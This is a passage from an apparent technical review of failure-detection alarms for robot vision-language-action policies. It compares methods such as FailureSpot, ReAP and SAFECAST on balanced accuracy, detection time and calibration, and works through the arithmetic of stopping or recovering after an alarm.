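Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, keep the whole-run labels but change what the network learns from them. One part of the loss compares a failed run with a successful one:

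max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run),

where m is a margin. It requires only that some moment in the failed run look worse than every moment in the successful one. A second part finds the sharpest rise in the failed run's score and pushes the average after it above the average before it. On simulated and real robots, this raised balanced accuracy by up to 11.7% over the best earlier classifier, and the alarms came close to the moments that people had marked as the start of failure.

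*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses human labels to improve on rough automatic ones. It first trains a network on rough labels computed from the robot's motions, which count as suspicious if they are large or inconsistent from one step to the next. People then mark when each run began to go wrong in the 15% of training-task runs for which the network's predictions are least certain.

With three LIBERO-10 tasks for training and seven for testing, FailureSpot separated moments of failure from normal ones better than SAFE did for π0 (90.5% against 76.6%) and π0-FAST (85.8% against 81.9%). It didn't improve on SAFE for OpenVLA, where the better version of FailureSpot scored 66.5% and SAFE scored 67.7%. For whole runs with OpenVLA, FailureSpot's best result was 56.1%, not much better than guessing.

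The rough labels alone did worse than guessing for π0, at 30.7%, likely because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp. Its motions then look calm and consistent, so a score that treats erratic motion as a sign of failure is misleading. π0-FAST tends to swing its arm about, and for that model the rough labels alone reached 73.3%. A motion signal that works for one policy may therefore not work for another.

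### Predicting the effect of the next motion

A scene can look normal just before the robot knocks something over. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a network that scores the current camera image with one that predicts how the robot's next planned motion will change that score. The alarm goes off if either network's output crosses its threshold. If each threshold causes false alarms in at most a share ε of good runs, the two together cause them in at most 2ε.

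The planned motion makes the predictor more accurate. In a test with OpenVLA, the predictor had a balanced accuracy of 76.4%. This fell to 66.5% when a motion from another run of the same task replaced the planned one, and to 60.3% when the predictor was retrained without motions.

They also compared ReAP with earlier alarms under the same protocol. The table gives balanced accuracy and then average detection time as a fraction of the run, with missed failures counted as 1.

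| Policy | logpZO | SAFE | FIPER | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 53%, 0.81 | 69%, 0.64 | 81%, 0.81 | 77%, 0.33 |
| π0 | 86%, 0.45 | 87%, 0.38 | 87%, 0.52 | 87%, 0.40 |
| π0.5 | 78%, 0.56 | 67%, 0.61 | 82%, 0.49 | 79%, 0.31 |
| Fast-WAM | 56%, 0.77 | 56%, 0.72 | 60%, 0.59 | 78%, 0.59 |

ReAP's main advantage is that it detects failures quickly. FIPER was more accurate with OpenVLA and π0.5 but raised alarms much later. With π0, all four methods were about equally accurate. On three real-world tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy ranged from 71% for folding cloth to 90% for stacking plates.

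### Calibrating for changed conditions

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) prepares SAFE for changes by rerunning the robot with distracting objects added to the scene or the instruction reworded, and including these runs in both training and calibration. Successful runs in cluttered scenes tend to have higher scores, so including them in calibration raises the band, which prevents false alarms but can also make the detector miss failures.

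They tested it under stronger changes, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting. The measure was F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. They averaged it over values of ε from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Test | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
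| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four tests. But with π0 on the real arm, an alarm that went off in every run would have had a higher F1 than either method, because about 58% of the runs failed. The averages also include settings with false-alarm rates as high as 0.9, which few teams would want.

Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes. The limit on false alarms would hold for new runs with the same mix of clutter and rewording as the calibration set, but not for kinds of change missing from that set.

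Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, show that detection accuracy can vary widely even for one kind of change to the scene. They make four slightly altered copies of π0.5 and use the disagreement among the copies and the original as the score, with a threshold calibrated on 50 successful runs in unchanged scenes. When they moved the objects, balanced accuracy was 90% in one set of LIBERO tasks and 61% in another, where the four other methods tested were all within a percentage point of 50%.

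### After the alarm

An alarm can make the robot stop, try again or hand over to a person. Stopping prevents damage if the alarm comes early enough, but it doesn't complete the task. In the example where 10% of runs fail, stopping at every alarm cuts the number of uninterrupted failures in 1,000 runs from 100 to 20. It also interrupts 45 runs that would have succeeded, so the success rate falls from 90% to 85.5%.

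Retrying or handing over can raise the success rate, depending on how often the recovery works. By the union bound,

P(task fails) ≤ P(failure without an alarm) + P(alarm, and the recovery fails).

With 20 missed failures and 125 alarms in 1,000 runs, a recovery that works 90% of the time leaves 32.5 failures, a success rate of about 97%. If the recovery works for 90% of the false alarms but only half of the real failures, perhaps because the robot repeats the same mistake, the success rate is 93.6%.

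None of these alarm systems guarantees recovery after an alarm. In the SAFE experiments, nobody intervened during the runs. ReAP ran on a moving robot, but its alarms were only recorded. Ma and colleagues leave intervention and recovery to future work. An alarm calibrated on failures would limit the first term of the bound, but limiting the second requires data on what happens after an alarm.

The whole-task calibration of Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, described with the task-success guarantee, comes closest. It counts a task as failed if the task fails even after the expert takes over, so the guarantee includes recovery. But the guarantee limits failures across all tasks, not among only those in which the expert took over.
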